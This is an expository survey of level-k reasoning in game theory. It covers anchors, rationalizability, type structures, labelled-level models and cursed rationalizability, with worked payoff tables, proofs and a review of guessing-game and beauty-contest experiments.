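Liu and Ziegler give a three-by-three game in which one player chooses a non-rationalizable action at every level. They also prove that no level chooses such an action if the anchor uses only rationalizable actions. Without a restriction on the anchor, the only general guarantee is that every choice above level 0 is 1-rationalizable. In most games this guarantee cannot be strengthened, because any level above 0 can be made to choose any given 1-rationalizable action with a suitable anchor and distribution of levels. The anchor can be a belief to which that action is the only best reply, with level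 0 so common that the higher levels barely move the player's belief away from the anchor.

This construction fails for an action that is never the only best reply. Suppose an action is a best reply only if the other player chooses U and M with equal probability and never chooses D. If D is the other player's dominant action, everyone at level 1 or above chooses it. A player above level 1 must then give D positive probability, so the first action is not a best reply for that player.

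### Rationalizable actions that no anchor reaches

Every rationalizable action arises at level 1 under some anchor, since any belief that justifies the action can serve as the anchor. In the undercutting game, varying the anchor also produces every k-rationalizable number at each higher level k. But Liu and Ziegler found a three-by-three game in which one rationalizable action cannot arise at level 2 under any anchor.

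| Row's payoff | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **M** | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **D** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The next table gives Column's payoffs, with Column's actions in the rows.

| Column's payoff | U | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **l** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **c** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **r** | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Column's action l is a best reply only if Row chooses U and M with probability 1/2 each. All three of Column's actions then have an expected payoff of 3. Every other action in the game is a best reply to some action of the other player, so elimination removes nothing and l is rationalizable.

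A level-2 Column can choose l only if U and M are both possible choices for a level-1 Row. But U is a best reply only if l has a probability of at least 2/3, and M is a best reply only if c has a probability of at least 2/3. No anchor can satisfy both conditions, so no level-2 Column chooses l.

This obstacle does not arise under rationalizability, because different beliefs can justify U and M. Column may be unsure whether Row expects l or c. In the level-k model, every level-1 Row has the same belief, the anchor.

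Column can still choose l at level 3 if the anchor has Row mixing equally between U and M. All three of Column's actions are then best replies at level 1, so Row can choose any action at level 2, and Column can choose l at level 3. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland had already constructed a four-by-four game in which, according to Liu and Ziegler, every action is rationalizable but some actions cannot arise at any level above 1 under any anchor.

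### Replying to mixtures of lower levels

In the level-k model, each level must reply to the level immediately below. This narrow rule may be why some actions are unreachable. In December 2026, the economists Liu and Ziegler tested this idea by letting a level-k player reply to any mixture of actions from levels 1 to k − 1. They chose the model and the question, and produced the proofs jointly with the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

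Under the wider rule, a level-k player's choice may not be k-rationalizable when k is high. Suppose the anchor in the five-number undercutting game names 5, so that level 1 names 4. A level-10 player who thinks the other is at level 1 names 3, which is not 3-rationalizable and so not 10-rationalizable. A level-k player's choice is still always 2-rationalizable, because everyone at levels 1 to k − 1 chooses a best reply to some belief.

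| What a level-k player above level 1 may reply to | What every choice satisfies | Rationalizable actions that no anchor produces above level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level k − 1 only | k-rationalizable | Exist in a four-by-four game |
| Any mixture of levels 1 to k − 1 | 2-rationalizable | Require at least nine actions in total |
| Any mixture of levels 0 to k − 1 | 1-rationalizable | None |

The last row has no unreachable actions because a player at any level may believe that the other is at level 0. Any belief that justifies an action can then serve as the anchor, and the action remains available at every higher level.

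### A game with nine actions

Liu and Ziegler's smallest example gives Row five actions and Column four.

| Row's payoff | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| **f** | −1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| **x** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **y** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **h** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Column's payoffs are as follows, again with Column's actions in the rows.

| Column's payoff | e | f | x | y | h |
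|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **c** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **d** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

All nine actions are rationalizable. For Row, h is the best reply to a, x to c, and y to d. If Row assigns probability 2/5 to c and 3/5 to d, e is best, with an expected payoff of 2.6. If the two probabilities are swapped, f is best. For Column, a is the best reply to e, b to x, c to an equal mixture of e and x, and d to an equal mixture of f and y.

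Row never chooses e or f above level 1, whatever the anchor. Each is a best response only if Row thinks c and d are both possible. If d is impossible, x gives Row a payoff at least 1 higher than e or f in every remaining column, and if c is impossible, y does. So it is enough to show that c and d never both become available to Column.

The actions c and d cannot both be best replies at level 1. Against any action of Row's, the payoffs from a and b add up to 4, so the better of the two has an expected payoff of at least 2. The payoffs from c and d add up to at most 3, so if they tie, each has an expected payoff of at most 1.5.

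Suppose that d is missing at level 1. Column can choose it later only if f and y are both available to Row. Otherwise a or b is better, because d pays 3 against each of f and y, while a pays 4 against f and b pays 4 against y.

But f and y cannot both be best replies for Row at level 1. Action f is at least as good as e only if c is at least as likely as d, and y is at least as good as x only if d is at least as likely as c, so c and d must be equally likely. If f and y also tie, c and d each have probability 1/3, and f and y each have an expected payoff of 4/3, less than the 2 that h guarantees.

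Row therefore starts without f or without y. As long as d is unavailable to Column, Row cannot add the missing action, because x is better than f and h is better than y. Column cannot add d until Row has both f and y, so Column never adds d at any level. If Column is missing c instead of d, the same argument applies with e and x in place of f and y.

The rationalizability argument for e avoids this deadlock because Row can believe that one kind of Column expects e or x and chooses c, while another expects f or y and chooses d. A single anchor cannot produce both kinds of Column, even when players may mix all the positive levels that follow from it. The game is also a counterexample for the ordinary level-k model, because that model allows fewer beliefs.

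### Why smaller games have no such action

To prove that nine is the minimum, Liu and Ziegler take each action and consider the set of beliefs to which it is a best reply. These sets are convex and together cover all possible beliefs. Liu and Ziegler then draw a diagram with a point for every action. A line joins two actions if there is a belief to which both are best replies. Under the same condition, a filled triangle joins three actions and a solid tetrahedron joins four.

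The nerve theorem, a result in topology, implies that the diagram is connected and has no holes. The number of points, minus the lines, plus the triangles, minus the tetrahedra, therefore equals 1. In the nine-action game, Row's diagram has 5 points, 7 lines and 3 triangles, and Column's has 4 points, 5 lines and 2 triangles.

We only need to consider games in which every action is rationalizable. If some anchor makes all of one player's actions available, all of the other player's actions become available at the next level, and every action can then arise above level 1. So in a counterexample, no anchor can make all of either player's actions available.

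With three actions, the diagram is either a filled triangle or a chain. In a filled triangle, some belief makes all three actions best replies, and using that belief as the anchor makes all three available at level 1. In a chain, an anchor can make the middle action and one end available at level 1. The other end shares a belief only with the middle action, and Liu and Ziegler prove that such an action is a best reply to some single action of the other player. A suitable anchor for that player then makes it available at level 2. Players with one or two actions are simpler, so each player in a counterexample needs at least four actions.

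That leaves the four-by-four case. A connected diagram with four points and no holes can take six shapes, and Liu and Ziegler rule out all except the one made of two triangles that share a side. If we number each player's actions so that the triangles are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4, Row's actions 3 and 4 are never best replies to the same belief.

Suppose Row's 3 were a best reply to a belief about the actions in just one of Column's triangles. An anchor could make that triangle available to Column, and actions 1, 2 and 4 available to Row, at level 1. Row's 3 would then become available at level 2, so Row would have all of its actions. The same argument applies to Row's 4. In a counterexample, Row's 3 and 4 must therefore be best replies only to beliefs that give positive probability to both Column's 3 and Column's 4.

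A 2020 theorem by Jonathan Weinstein rules this out. If two actions are never best replies to the same belief, some mixture of the player's other actions strictly dominates a mixture of the two. Here, a mixture of Row's actions 1 and 2 must strictly dominate a mixture of 3 and 4. Liu and Ziegler show that Row's 3 and 4 must also each be a best reply to some belief that puts probability only on Column's 3 and 4.

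Let the probability of Column's 4 rise from 0 to 1, with Column's 3 taking the rest. The expected payoff of each of Row's actions is linear in this probability. Row's 3 pays less than the better of 1 and 2 at both ends, but matches it somewhere in between. This can happen only if the lines for 1 and 2 cross, and Row's 3 must then pay at least as much as both where they cross. The same is true of Row's 4. At the crossing, every mixture of 1 and 2 therefore has the same payoff, which is no higher than that of any mixture of 3 and 4. This contradicts the strict dominance, so no four-by-four game works.

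### Cursed rationalizability

In the level-k model, a player's error is in the anchor, since every later step is a correct best reply. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, instead study players who repeat an error at every step, in games where some players have private information about the payoffs. A cursed player can predict how often others will take each action but ignores what those actions reveal about their information. Cohen and Li repeatedly remove every action that is not a best reply for such a player under any belief about the others' remaining actions.

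In their example, the state of a market is good with probability 3/4 and bad otherwise. Player 1 sees the state and participates only when it is good. Player 2 must decide whether to enter without seeing the state. Entering gives player 2 a payoff of 1 if player 1 participates. If player 1 stays away, entering gives −1 in the good state and −5 in the bad one. Staying out gives 0.

A player 2 who understands player 1's behaviour knows that player 1 stays away only in the bad state. Entering is therefore worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5 = −1/2, so player 2 stays out. A cursed player 2 also expects player 1 to stay away a quarter of the time, but treats this as unrelated to the state. The average payoff from entering alone then seems to be −2 instead of −5, so entering appears to be worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4.

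A level-1 player 2 can also enter if the anchor has player 1 participate with the same probability in both states. That probability must be at least 2/3, so a uniform anchor is not enough. More generally, Cohen and Li prove that in two-player games, anchors that ignore private information produce exactly the level-1 actions that survive the first round of cursed reasoning.

The two models make different predictions at higher levels. Level-k actions always survive k rounds of interim correlated rationalizability, a version of rationalizability for games with private information. In the example, a level-2 player 2 expects player 1 to participate only in the good state and stays out under every anchor. A cursed player 2 enters after any number of rounds.

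## Theorems: what a player's level says about reasoning

In the undercutting game with numbers up to 100 and an anchor of 50, a level-2 player names 48 because they expect the other player to name 49. They may be unable to reason any further, or they may be able to work out that a level-10 player would name 40 but think the other player will stop after one step. In the second case, naming 40 would be a mistake because it earns nothing against 49.

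### A limit on thought or a belief about others

Researchers have used "level" in both senses. Liu and Ziegler trace the first to early papers by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, who treated a level as the depth of a player's own reasoning. Later authors treated it as a restriction on what the player believes. Georganas, Healy and Weber use both, describing a level as a measure of strategic sophistication or, more precisely, of a player's belief about the sophistication of opponents. Crawford and colleagues think people stop early mainly because they don't expect others to go further. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2026) write in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* that recent experiments often suggest the same.

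The two readings can predict different behaviour when the opponent changes. A player who could think further may switch from 48 to 40 on learning that the opponent is an expert, but a player who cannot get past two steps cannot work out 40. Liu and Ziegler object that a distribution of levels, the usual summary of experimental data, does not separate beliefs from depth of reasoning. If levels rise from one setting to another, either may have changed. Depth itself may not be a fixed trait. Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta have proposed a model in which it depends on both the player's ability and the payoffs.

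Kets formalizes the "limit" reading by modelling players with finite depth of reasoning. Two other approaches model players who can reason without limit, to find how much level-k behaviour their beliefs alone can explain.

### Type structures built on an anchor

Brandenburger and colleagues use type structures in which all beliefs trace back to the anchor. A 1-type is a type whose belief about play is the anchor. A 2-type is certain that the other player is a 1-type, a 3-type is certain that the other player is a 2-type, and so on. Every type in the structure must be a k-type for at least one k.

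They call such a structure complete if it contains no further restrictions. In a complete structure, for every k, any belief that gives probability 1 to the other player being a k-type is held by some (k + 1)-type. They prove that a complete level-k type structure exists for every anchor. Their construction starts from an ordinary complete structure, keeps only the types that qualify, and adjusts the beliefs of some 1-types where those beliefs refer to removed types.

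In the undercutting game with numbers up to 5 and an anchor that names 3, a 1-type expects a 3, and a 2-type is certain that the other player expects a 3. The best reply to 3 is 2, but a 2-type need not expect a 2, because they may think the other player will carelessly name 5 despite expecting a 3. Being a 2-type restricts what a player thinks the other believes, but it restricts what they think the other will do only if they also believe the other is rational.

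### When type and order match

In a complete level-k type structure, the k-types whose order of rationality is at least k choose exactly the level-k actions (Brandenburger and colleagues, Theorem 6.1). In the example, a rational 1-type names 2. A 2-type who believes the other player is rational must expect 2, and so names 1.

The proof repeats this step by induction on k. Suppose the result holds for k. A (k + 1)-type with an order of at least k + 1 is certain that the other player is a k-type with an order of at least k, and therefore expects a level-k action. The (k + 1)-type chooses a best reply to that expectation, which is a level-(k + 1) action. The converse uses completeness, as the benchmark theorem does, to supply a (k + 1)-type who expects level-k actions from k-types of order at least k.

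Without completeness, some level-k actions can be missing. Suppose the anchor names 5, and the structure's only 2-type expects the other player to name 5. No rational player names 5, so this 2-type does not believe the other player is rational. The structure therefore has no 2-type of order 2, although a level-2 player in this game names 3.

Ties can also cause a gap. Suppose we change the game so that a player wins by undercutting by either one or two, and keep the anchor at 5. A level-1 player may name 4 or 3, so a level-2 player may name 3, 2 or 1. If the only 2-type expects a 4, that player may name 3 or 2, but never 1.

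### When the anchor drops out

Brandenburger and colleagues' Theorem 7.1 shows that an anchored structure can permit more than the level-k actions. If we consider all the types in a complete level-k type structure, and not only the k-types, the actions compatible with an order of at least m are exactly the m-rationalizable ones. These are the same actions as in an ordinary complete structure, and they do not depend on the anchor.

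In the game with an anchor of 3, players at level 1 and above name only 2 or 1. But the anchored structure contains players who rationally name 4 or 3.

| Number named | Player's type | Number expected from the other | Type expected of the other | Player's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 2-type | 5 | A 1-type | 1 |
| **3** | 3-type | 4 | The 2-type who names 4 | 2 |
| **2** | 4-type | 3 | The 3-type who names 3 | 3 |
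| **1** | 5-type | 2 | The 4-type who names 2 | 4 |

The player who names 4 thinks the other player expects a 3 but will name 5. Naming 4 is the best reply to that belief, but the player's order is only 1 because the imagined opponent is irrational. The player who names 3 has an order of 2 because they expect to meet this 2-type, who is rational. The order rises by one in each later row in the same way.

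The general proof follows the steps of the benchmark theorem, but uses one level more than the order requires. A 2-type may expect any action from a 1-type, so every 1-rationalizable action is the choice of some rational 2-type. Some 3-type can expect those choices from those 2-types, and repeating this step shows that every m-rationalizable action is the choice of some (m + 1)-type with an order of at least m. The 1-type at the bottom of the chain still has the anchor in mind, but the anchor no longer constrains its action.

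### Inferring an order from a level

Given these results, a player's level is a poor guide to their order of rationality. If the anchor is 3, a researcher will assign level 1 to someone who names 2. But the player who names 2 in the table has an order of 3. This player expects a 3, which matches the anchor, so they meet the definition of a 1-type as well as a 4-type.

The same researcher will assign anyone who names 3 or 4 to level 0, the level for players who do not reason. Yet a player who names 4 may be rational, and a player who names 3 may be rational and also believe that the other player is rational. Brandenburger and colleagues find the same pattern in a small three-player guessing game.

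They conclude that a level-k choice shows that a player's highest possible order is k only if the action is k-rationalizable but not (k + 1)-rationalizable. With an anchor of 5, the first three levels choose 4, 3 and 2, and each choice meets this condition. But the anchor adds nothing to the inference, because the k-rationalizable sets give the same upper bound without it.

Some anchors limit the order of each type. A uniform anchor in the five-number game gives 5 a probability of 1/5, so a 1-type cannot be certain that the other player is rational, and the 1-type's order is therefore at most 1. A 2-type is certain that the other player is a 1-type, so its own order is at most 2. A k-type has an order of at most k whenever the anchor gives each player a positive probability of choosing a strictly dominated action. This limit would help an observer who could see types, but it doesn't help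 one who sees only actions, because the m-rationalizable actions all occur among the types of level m and above.

Friedenberg, Brandenburger and Kneeland's *From Anchors to Hierarchies*, the 2025 version of this work, keeps both theorems, according to Liu and Ziegler. The result for all types now comes before the result for k-types. The paper also includes the four-by-four game with actions that no anchor produces above level 1.

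### Levels as private labels

In Brandenburger and colleagues' structures, a level describes a player's beliefs, so one player can have several levels. Liu and Ziegler instead give each player a single label (0, 1, 2 and so on), which the other player cannot see. They track this label, k, separately from n, the order to which the player reasons about rationality.

The labels turn the original game into a larger one in which players are uncertain about each other's labels as well as their actions. A label's number does not measure a player's intelligence. A label-0 player gets a payoff of 0 whatever anyone does, so every action is a best reply and following the anchor counts as rational. Players with any other label have the payoffs of the original game.

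Belief restrictions distinguish the labels. A player who thinks the other may have label 0 must expect the anchor's behaviour from a player with that label. Each player must also be certain that the other's label is lower than their own. Liu and Ziegler assume that these restrictions are common belief, and then eliminate combinations of label and action in rounds. A combination survives a round if the action is a best reply to some belief that the label allows and that puts probability 1 on combinations not yet eliminated. The combinations that survive n rounds are those compatible with an order of n in the larger game.

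A player with label k never needs more than k rounds of reasoning. A label-1 player expects only the anchor, so one round settles the choice. A label-2 player expects only labels 0 and 1, so a second round settles it, and so on. Further reasoning would change nothing, so in this framework beliefs alone can make a player look unable to reason further. Capping n adds a real limit, and Liu and Ziegler note that their results then hold up to the cap.

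### Any lower label

The weakest restrictions let a player hold any belief about which lower label the other player has. Liu and Ziegler call the result downward rationalizability. In the two-by-two game with a uniform anchor, Row with label 1 chooses Down. With label 2, Row may believe Column has label 0 and still choose Down, or believe Column has label 1 and choose Up. Row can make the same two choices with any higher label.

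Among labels above 0, a player with a higher label may hold any belief open to a player with a lower one, so the set of permitted actions can only grow with the label. A high label is therefore not equivalent to a high order of rationality, since more rounds of elimination in the original game can only shrink the set.

If the observer doesn't know the anchor, downward rationalizability excludes only strictly dominated actions, however high the label, because players with high labels can still reply to the anchor. Liu and Ziegler conclude that someone designing an auction or other market who knows neither the anchor nor the players' labels should rely only on players avoiding dominated actions. In the two-by-two game, such a designer could count on Column choosing Left, but not on Row choosing Up.

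### Exactly one label lower

Liu and Ziegler obtain the ordinary level-k model by requiring a player with label k to be certain that the other player has label k − 1. They prove that the player's possible choices are exactly the level-k actions if n is at least k, and exactly the n-rationalizable actions if n is less than k.

The next table applies this theorem to the five-number undercutting game with an anchor of 3.

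| Player's label | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **2** | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **3** | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **4** | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1 |

A player with label 4 is certain that the other player has label 3, that the other is certain of facing label 2, and so on down to label 0. The anchor matters only at the fourth step. If this player has an order of 2, they reply to someone with label 3 who is replying to someone with label 2, and reason no further. Label 2 could do anything, so the player could choose any 2-rationalizable number.

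The table partly answers whether a player's level reflects a limit on their reasoning or a belief about the other player. Someone who names 2 may have label 1 and reason without limit, and avoid naming 1 only because of what they believe about the other player. They may instead have label 4 and an order of 3, so that their reasoning stops one step too soon. The choice of 2 does not show which is the case. Naming 3 or 4 does indicate a limit, because in this model only players whose order is lower than their label choose those numbers. But this inference depends on the assumed anchor being right. If the true anchor is 4, then 3 is the level-1 choice.

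### A fixed mix of lower labels

For the cognitive hierarchy model, Liu and Ziegler require every player with label k to weight the lower labels by their relative frequencies in the population. When n is at least k, the possible choices are again exactly those of the original model. When n is less than k, the possible choices may differ from the n-rationalizable actions. Every player now thinks label 0 is possible, so the anchor affects choices from the first step of reasoning.

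Liu and Ziegler call a label consistent with order n if every choice possible for that label at order n is n-rationalizable in the original game. In the level-k case, label n and every higher label are consistent with order n, and their choices together make up the n-rationalizable set. Lower labels can be inconsistent with order n. In the table, a player with label 1 and an order of 4 names 2, which is not 4-rationalizable. The order of 4 is possible only because label 0 counts as rational in the larger game. In the original game, a player who expects the other to name 3 cannot believe that the other has an order of 3.

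Liu and Ziegler found that in the cognitive hierarchy case, no label guarantees a 2-rationalizable action. In the two-by-two game with a uniform anchor and a mean level of 1, Row puts enough weight on label 0 to choose Down at every label. Only Up is 2-rationalizable, so none of Row's labels is consistent with an order of 2 or more.

An experimenter who fits a cognitive hierarchy model and classifies Row as level 5 therefore cannot conclude that Row's choice survives even the second step of elimination. The experimenter could conclude this from a level-k model, because level-5 actions in that model are always 5-rationalizable.

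### Strzalecki's cognitive types

Tomasz Strzalecki had already modelled players' uncertainty about each other's levels explicitly in 2014. In his model, a player's type consists of a level and a belief about the other player's type, whose level must be lower. Level-0 types follow the anchor. In what he calls a cognitive equilibrium, all other types choose a best reply to the behaviour they expect from lower-level types.

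Two players at the same level can therefore disagree about their opponents. In the two-by-two game with a uniform anchor, one level-2 Row might think Column is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1. This Row gives Right a probability of 1/4 and chooses Down. Another level-2 Row might think Column is at level 0 with probability 1/5. This Row gives Right a probability of 1/10 and chooses Up. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models rule this out because each assigns all players of the same level the same belief about others' levels.

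An analyst who uses Strzalecki's model has to specify the types and their beliefs in full. Downward rationalizability instead allows every belief about lower labels and collects the resulting choices. Liu and Ziegler conjecture that these are the choices an analyst would find by going through all of Strzalecki's type spaces. The two Rows support this for level 2 of the two-by-two game, since between them they choose both actions that downward rationalizability permits.

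Both models assign each player a single level and leave open which lower levels the player considers possible. Brandenburger and colleagues' k-types must be certain of a (k − 1)-type, but their level is not specified separately from their beliefs. Those beliefs are about the original game, in which naming 5 is irrational for everyone. Belief in rationality can therefore exclude some of their types, whereas it excludes none of Liu and Ziegler's labels.

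### Can tailored beliefs justify anything?

The theorem that recovers the level-k actions from k-types applies a different standard to each type: 1-types need only be rational, 2-types need an order of 2, and so on. Brandenburger and colleagues warn that a researcher who can fit the conditions to the beliefs may end up justifying any solution. For example, someone who wants a theory in which everybody names 4 could admit only types that expect a 5, and require only that players be rational. The theory would predict 4, but it would not explain why anyone should expect a 5.

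Overlapping types make the problem worse. The player who names 2 with an order of 3 is both a 1-type and a 4-type. As a 1-type, this player easily meets the standard, but as a 4-type they fall one order short. The player's beliefs don't determine which standard should apply.

Brandenburger and colleagues looked for a condition weaker than completeness under which a single standard would yield the level-k actions. They rejected any condition that refers to those actions, since it would assume the result. One alternative requires the (k + 1)-types to include every belief about which k-type the other player is. This isn't enough, because in the game with ties, a structure with one k-type for each k satisfies the condition but can still leave out a level-2 action.

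Another alternative is to require that the structure's 3-types include every belief about the other player's actions. A structure can meet this condition with 3-types who always attribute each action they expect to a 2-type for whom it is not a best reply. None of these 3-types believes that the other player is rational, so requiring that belief excludes even the ordinary level-3 choice.

Liu and Ziegler's approach answers part of the objection. They hold all labels above 0 to the same standard, and they state their restrictions only in terms of labels and the anchor, not the actions the level-k model predicts. But some of the tailoring is now in the beliefs. A player with label 3 expects label 2 because the restriction requires it, and a different restriction produces the cognitive hierarchy model instead. The theorems show that level-k play is compatible with unlimited reasoning under these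 beliefs, but they give players no reason to hold them. Liu and Ziegler also do not try to explain the anchor, which counts as rational only because label 0 has a constant payoff.

Observed behaviour can still contradict a model of this kind if the researcher fixes the restrictions and the anchor before seeing the data. With an anchor of 3, for example, the model predicts that no player whose order is at least as high as their label will choose 4 in the five-number game. A researcher who sets the anchor after seeing a player choose 4 could set it at 5 and count that choice as level 1.

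## Choice experiments: guessing games and the 11–20 game

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A good competitor has to predict what the others will predict. In the version economists study, each player names a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come close to two thirds of the average. Hervé Moulin used this game in a 1986 book to explain rationalizability, and experimenters have since used it to estimate how many steps of reasoning people take. The benchmark for those estimates depends on the game's payoff rule.

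### Paying for distance

In *Uncovering seeds*, Ballester, Vorsatz and Ponti (2021) consider groups of three in which each player loses the squared distance between their guess and a target. The target is two thirds of the average of the other two guesses.

A player who is unsure of the target should guess its expected value. The expected squared distance is the variance of the target plus the squared distance between the guess and the expected target, and the player can reduce only the second term. The best reply is therefore two thirds of the average the player expects from the others.

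In the first round that expected average can be anything from 0 to 100, so best replies run from 0 to 66.7. In the second round nobody expects an average above 66.7, so best replies run from 0 to 44.4. The k-rationalizable guesses run from 0 to 100 × (2/3)^k. Only 0 survives every round, but no finite number of rounds removes all the other guesses. Attitudes to risk make no difference here, because in each round the upper limit is closer than any higher guess to every target still possible.

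With an anchor of 50, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

| k | Level-k guess, anchor 50 | Highest k-rationalizable guess |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| **2** | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| **3** | 14.8 | 29.6 |
| **4** | 9.9 | 19.8 |

The level-k guess is half the highest k-rationalizable guess. One more round of elimination lowers that upper limit to two thirds of its value, which is still above the level-k guess, and a second round lowers it to four ninths, which is below. A level-k guess is therefore (k + 1)-rationalizable but not (k + 2)-rationalizable. Someone who guesses 33.3 may have an order of rationality of 2, although a researcher who assumes an anchor of 50 will assign them level 1. The level and the order of rationality would agree if the anchor were 100.

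The gap is wider when the multiplier is closer to 1. If the target is 0.9 times the average, a level-1 player guesses 45. Every guess up to 47.8 survives seven rounds of elimination, so this player's order could be as high as 7.

### A prize for the closest guess

Most experiments instead pay a fixed prize to the player whose guess is closest to the target, and players who tie share it. The average usually includes the player's own guess. These rules change the benchmark more than one might expect.

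Suppose three players each name a whole number from 0 to 100, and the target is two thirds of their average. If two players name 100 and the third names a lower number x, the target is (2/9)(200 + x). This is below the midpoint between x and 100 by (5x + 100)/18, so the target is closer to x and the third player wins the whole prize. No other outcome is better for that player, so every number from 0 to 99 is a best reply to the belief that both of the others will name 100.

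Naming 100 is never a best reply, because picking at random from 0 to 99 strictly dominates it. A guess above both others never wins, since the target is always closer to the second-highest guess, and two players who both name 100 lose to a third who names less. Naming 100 therefore earns something only if all three players do so, and then each gets a third of the prize. A player who picks at random from 0 to 99 wins the whole prize against two guesses of 100. Against any other pair of guesses, this player has some chance of matching the lower one, which earns at least a third of the prize. The first round removes only 100.

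In the second round, 99 is the highest number left, and the same argument removes only that number. After k rounds, every number up to 100 − k remains, so only 0 is left after 100 rounds. A guess of 90 survives ten rounds, though it would be irrational if payoffs fell with the squared distance from the target.

If players may name any number, not only whole ones, elimination rules out even less. Each number between 0 and 100 wins outright if all the others name the same slightly higher number, and 0 is a best reply if they all name 0. The numbers below 100 therefore form a best-reply set and are all rationalizable, however many players there are.

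The familiar limits of 66.7, 44.4 and so on come from weak dominance. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), the experiment that made the game well known, pointed out that 66.7 weakly dominates every higher number. If all players remove these numbers, 44.4 weakly dominates the remaining numbers above it, and so on down to 0. But 90 is still a best reply for a player who is certain that everyone else will name 100.

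### Nagel's first rounds

Nagel ran ten sessions with 15 to 18 students each. The students played four rounds in the same group, and the winner of each round received 20 Deutschmarks, about 13 dollars. The multiplier was 1/2, 2/3 or 4/3, depending on the session.

| Multiplier | Students | Average first guess | Level-1 guess, anchor 50 | Level-2 guess, anchor 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 48 | 27.1 | 25 | 12.5 |
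| **2/3** | 67 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| **4/3** | 51 | 60.1 | 66.7 | 88.9 |

When the multiplier was below 1, nobody guessed 0 in the first round, and only 6 per cent guessed below 10. Nagel drew an interval around each level's guess and found that nearly half of the students guessed within the intervals for levels 1 and 2. With a multiplier of 2/3, for example, these intervals ran from 30 to 37 and from 20 to 25. Between 6 and 10 per cent of guesses, depending on the multiplier, were at level 3 or beyond. For all three multipliers, guesses were more concentrated in the intervals than chance would explain.

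Ten per cent of the students with a multiplier of 2/3 guessed above 67. Since only the closest guess won, each of these students may have had a belief that justified the guess, even though they would count as irrational on many accounts.

The prize also makes level 1 less precise than it appears in the table. A student in a group of 15 who expects everyone else to name exactly 50 wins with any whole number from 14 to 49. All 36 of these guesses are best replies, including 33, the natural choice for someone who aims at the target. Nagel also noted that a player's own guess shifts the average slightly, and found no sign that students tried to correct for this.

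Nagel considered whether students might have started from 100, as someone who eliminates dominated numbers would. With a multiplier of 1/2, this only renumbers the steps, because 50 is the first step down from 100. With a multiplier of 4/3, however, no number is even weakly dominated and the best reply to 100 is 100, so a start at 100 cannot explain why guesses cluster near 66.7 and 88.9.

In later rounds the median guess fell in every session with a multiplier below 1. By the fourth round, more than half of the guesses in the sessions with a multiplier of 1/2 were below 1. But when Nagel measured each guess against the previous round's average, the most common choice was still about two steps below it. On average, 73 per cent of the changes in a session followed a simple rule: students who had guessed too high, relative to the earlier average, went lower next time, and those who had guessed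 too low went higher. Guesses can therefore approach 0 without anyone's order of rationality increasing.

### Smaller groups

Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt published a similar experiment in 1998 with groups of three or seven. According to Costa-Gomes and Crawford's *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (2004), the multipliers were 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and guesses ran from 0 to 100 in some games and from 100 to 200 in others.

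The second range makes the number of rounds finite. With a multiplier of 1.3, the lowest guess left is 130 after one round and 169 after two, and the third round leaves only 200. With a multiplier of 1.1, reaching 200 takes eight rounds. Participants rarely made the equilibrium guess at first, even though three rounds were enough in the easiest game. According to Costa-Gomes and Crawford, most first guesses in this experiment and in Nagel's were consistent with at most three rounds of elimination. Since both experiments paid only the closest guess, that count relies on weak dominance.

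With only two players, the lower number always wins. If they name different numbers a and b, the target is (a + b)/3, which is below the midpoint between them. Naming 0 therefore ties with 0 and beats everything else, so it weakly dominates every other number. *The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) introduced this version because a player can find the solution without reasoning about the other player.

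In a companion paper, *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, Grosskopf and Nagel (2007) report first guesses by 132 first-year students in Barcelona with no training in game theory. Only 13 chose 0, and 28 chose a number above 50. These guesses did not differ significantly from the first guesses of students who started in a larger group.

In a large group, a student who knows that 0 is the equilibrium may still have a good reason to name a higher number, because others probably will too. This reason does not apply with two players. A guess of 20 is a best reply only for a player who is certain the other will name more than 20, and anyone with the slightest doubt does better with 0. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that most students had not looked for a dominant choice, and that the same was probably true in larger groups.

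Their later rounds support this. In the last of ten rounds with the same partner, 25 of the 34 students who had seen their partner's guesses chose 0, compared with 12 of the 46 who had learned only whether they won and 13 of the 52 who had learned nothing. Students who played in a large group first and then moved to pairs raised their guesses, even though choosing 0 could no longer lose.

Another possibility is that students misunderstood the game. *The control of game form recognition in experiments* attributes much of the failure to choose 0 to instructions and procedures, and finds that many participants did not understand how their choices determined their payoffs. If so, their guesses are poor evidence about their rationality, because a student who misreads the rules may be choosing well in the game they think they are playing.

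### Separating levels from elimination

A player can reach the same guess by two different methods. Someone who eliminates the guesses above 66.7 and treats the rest as equally likely expects an average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2, which is also the level-2 guess. Costa-Gomes and Crawford show that when the multiplier is below 1 and guesses start at 0, players who carry out k rounds of elimination and then give the remaining guesses equal weight choose the same number as level-(k + 1) players, for every k.

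To separate the two, Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave the players in each pair different multipliers and limits on their guesses. Players earned more the closer their guess was to their own multiplier times the other player's guess, so elimination works by strict dominance.

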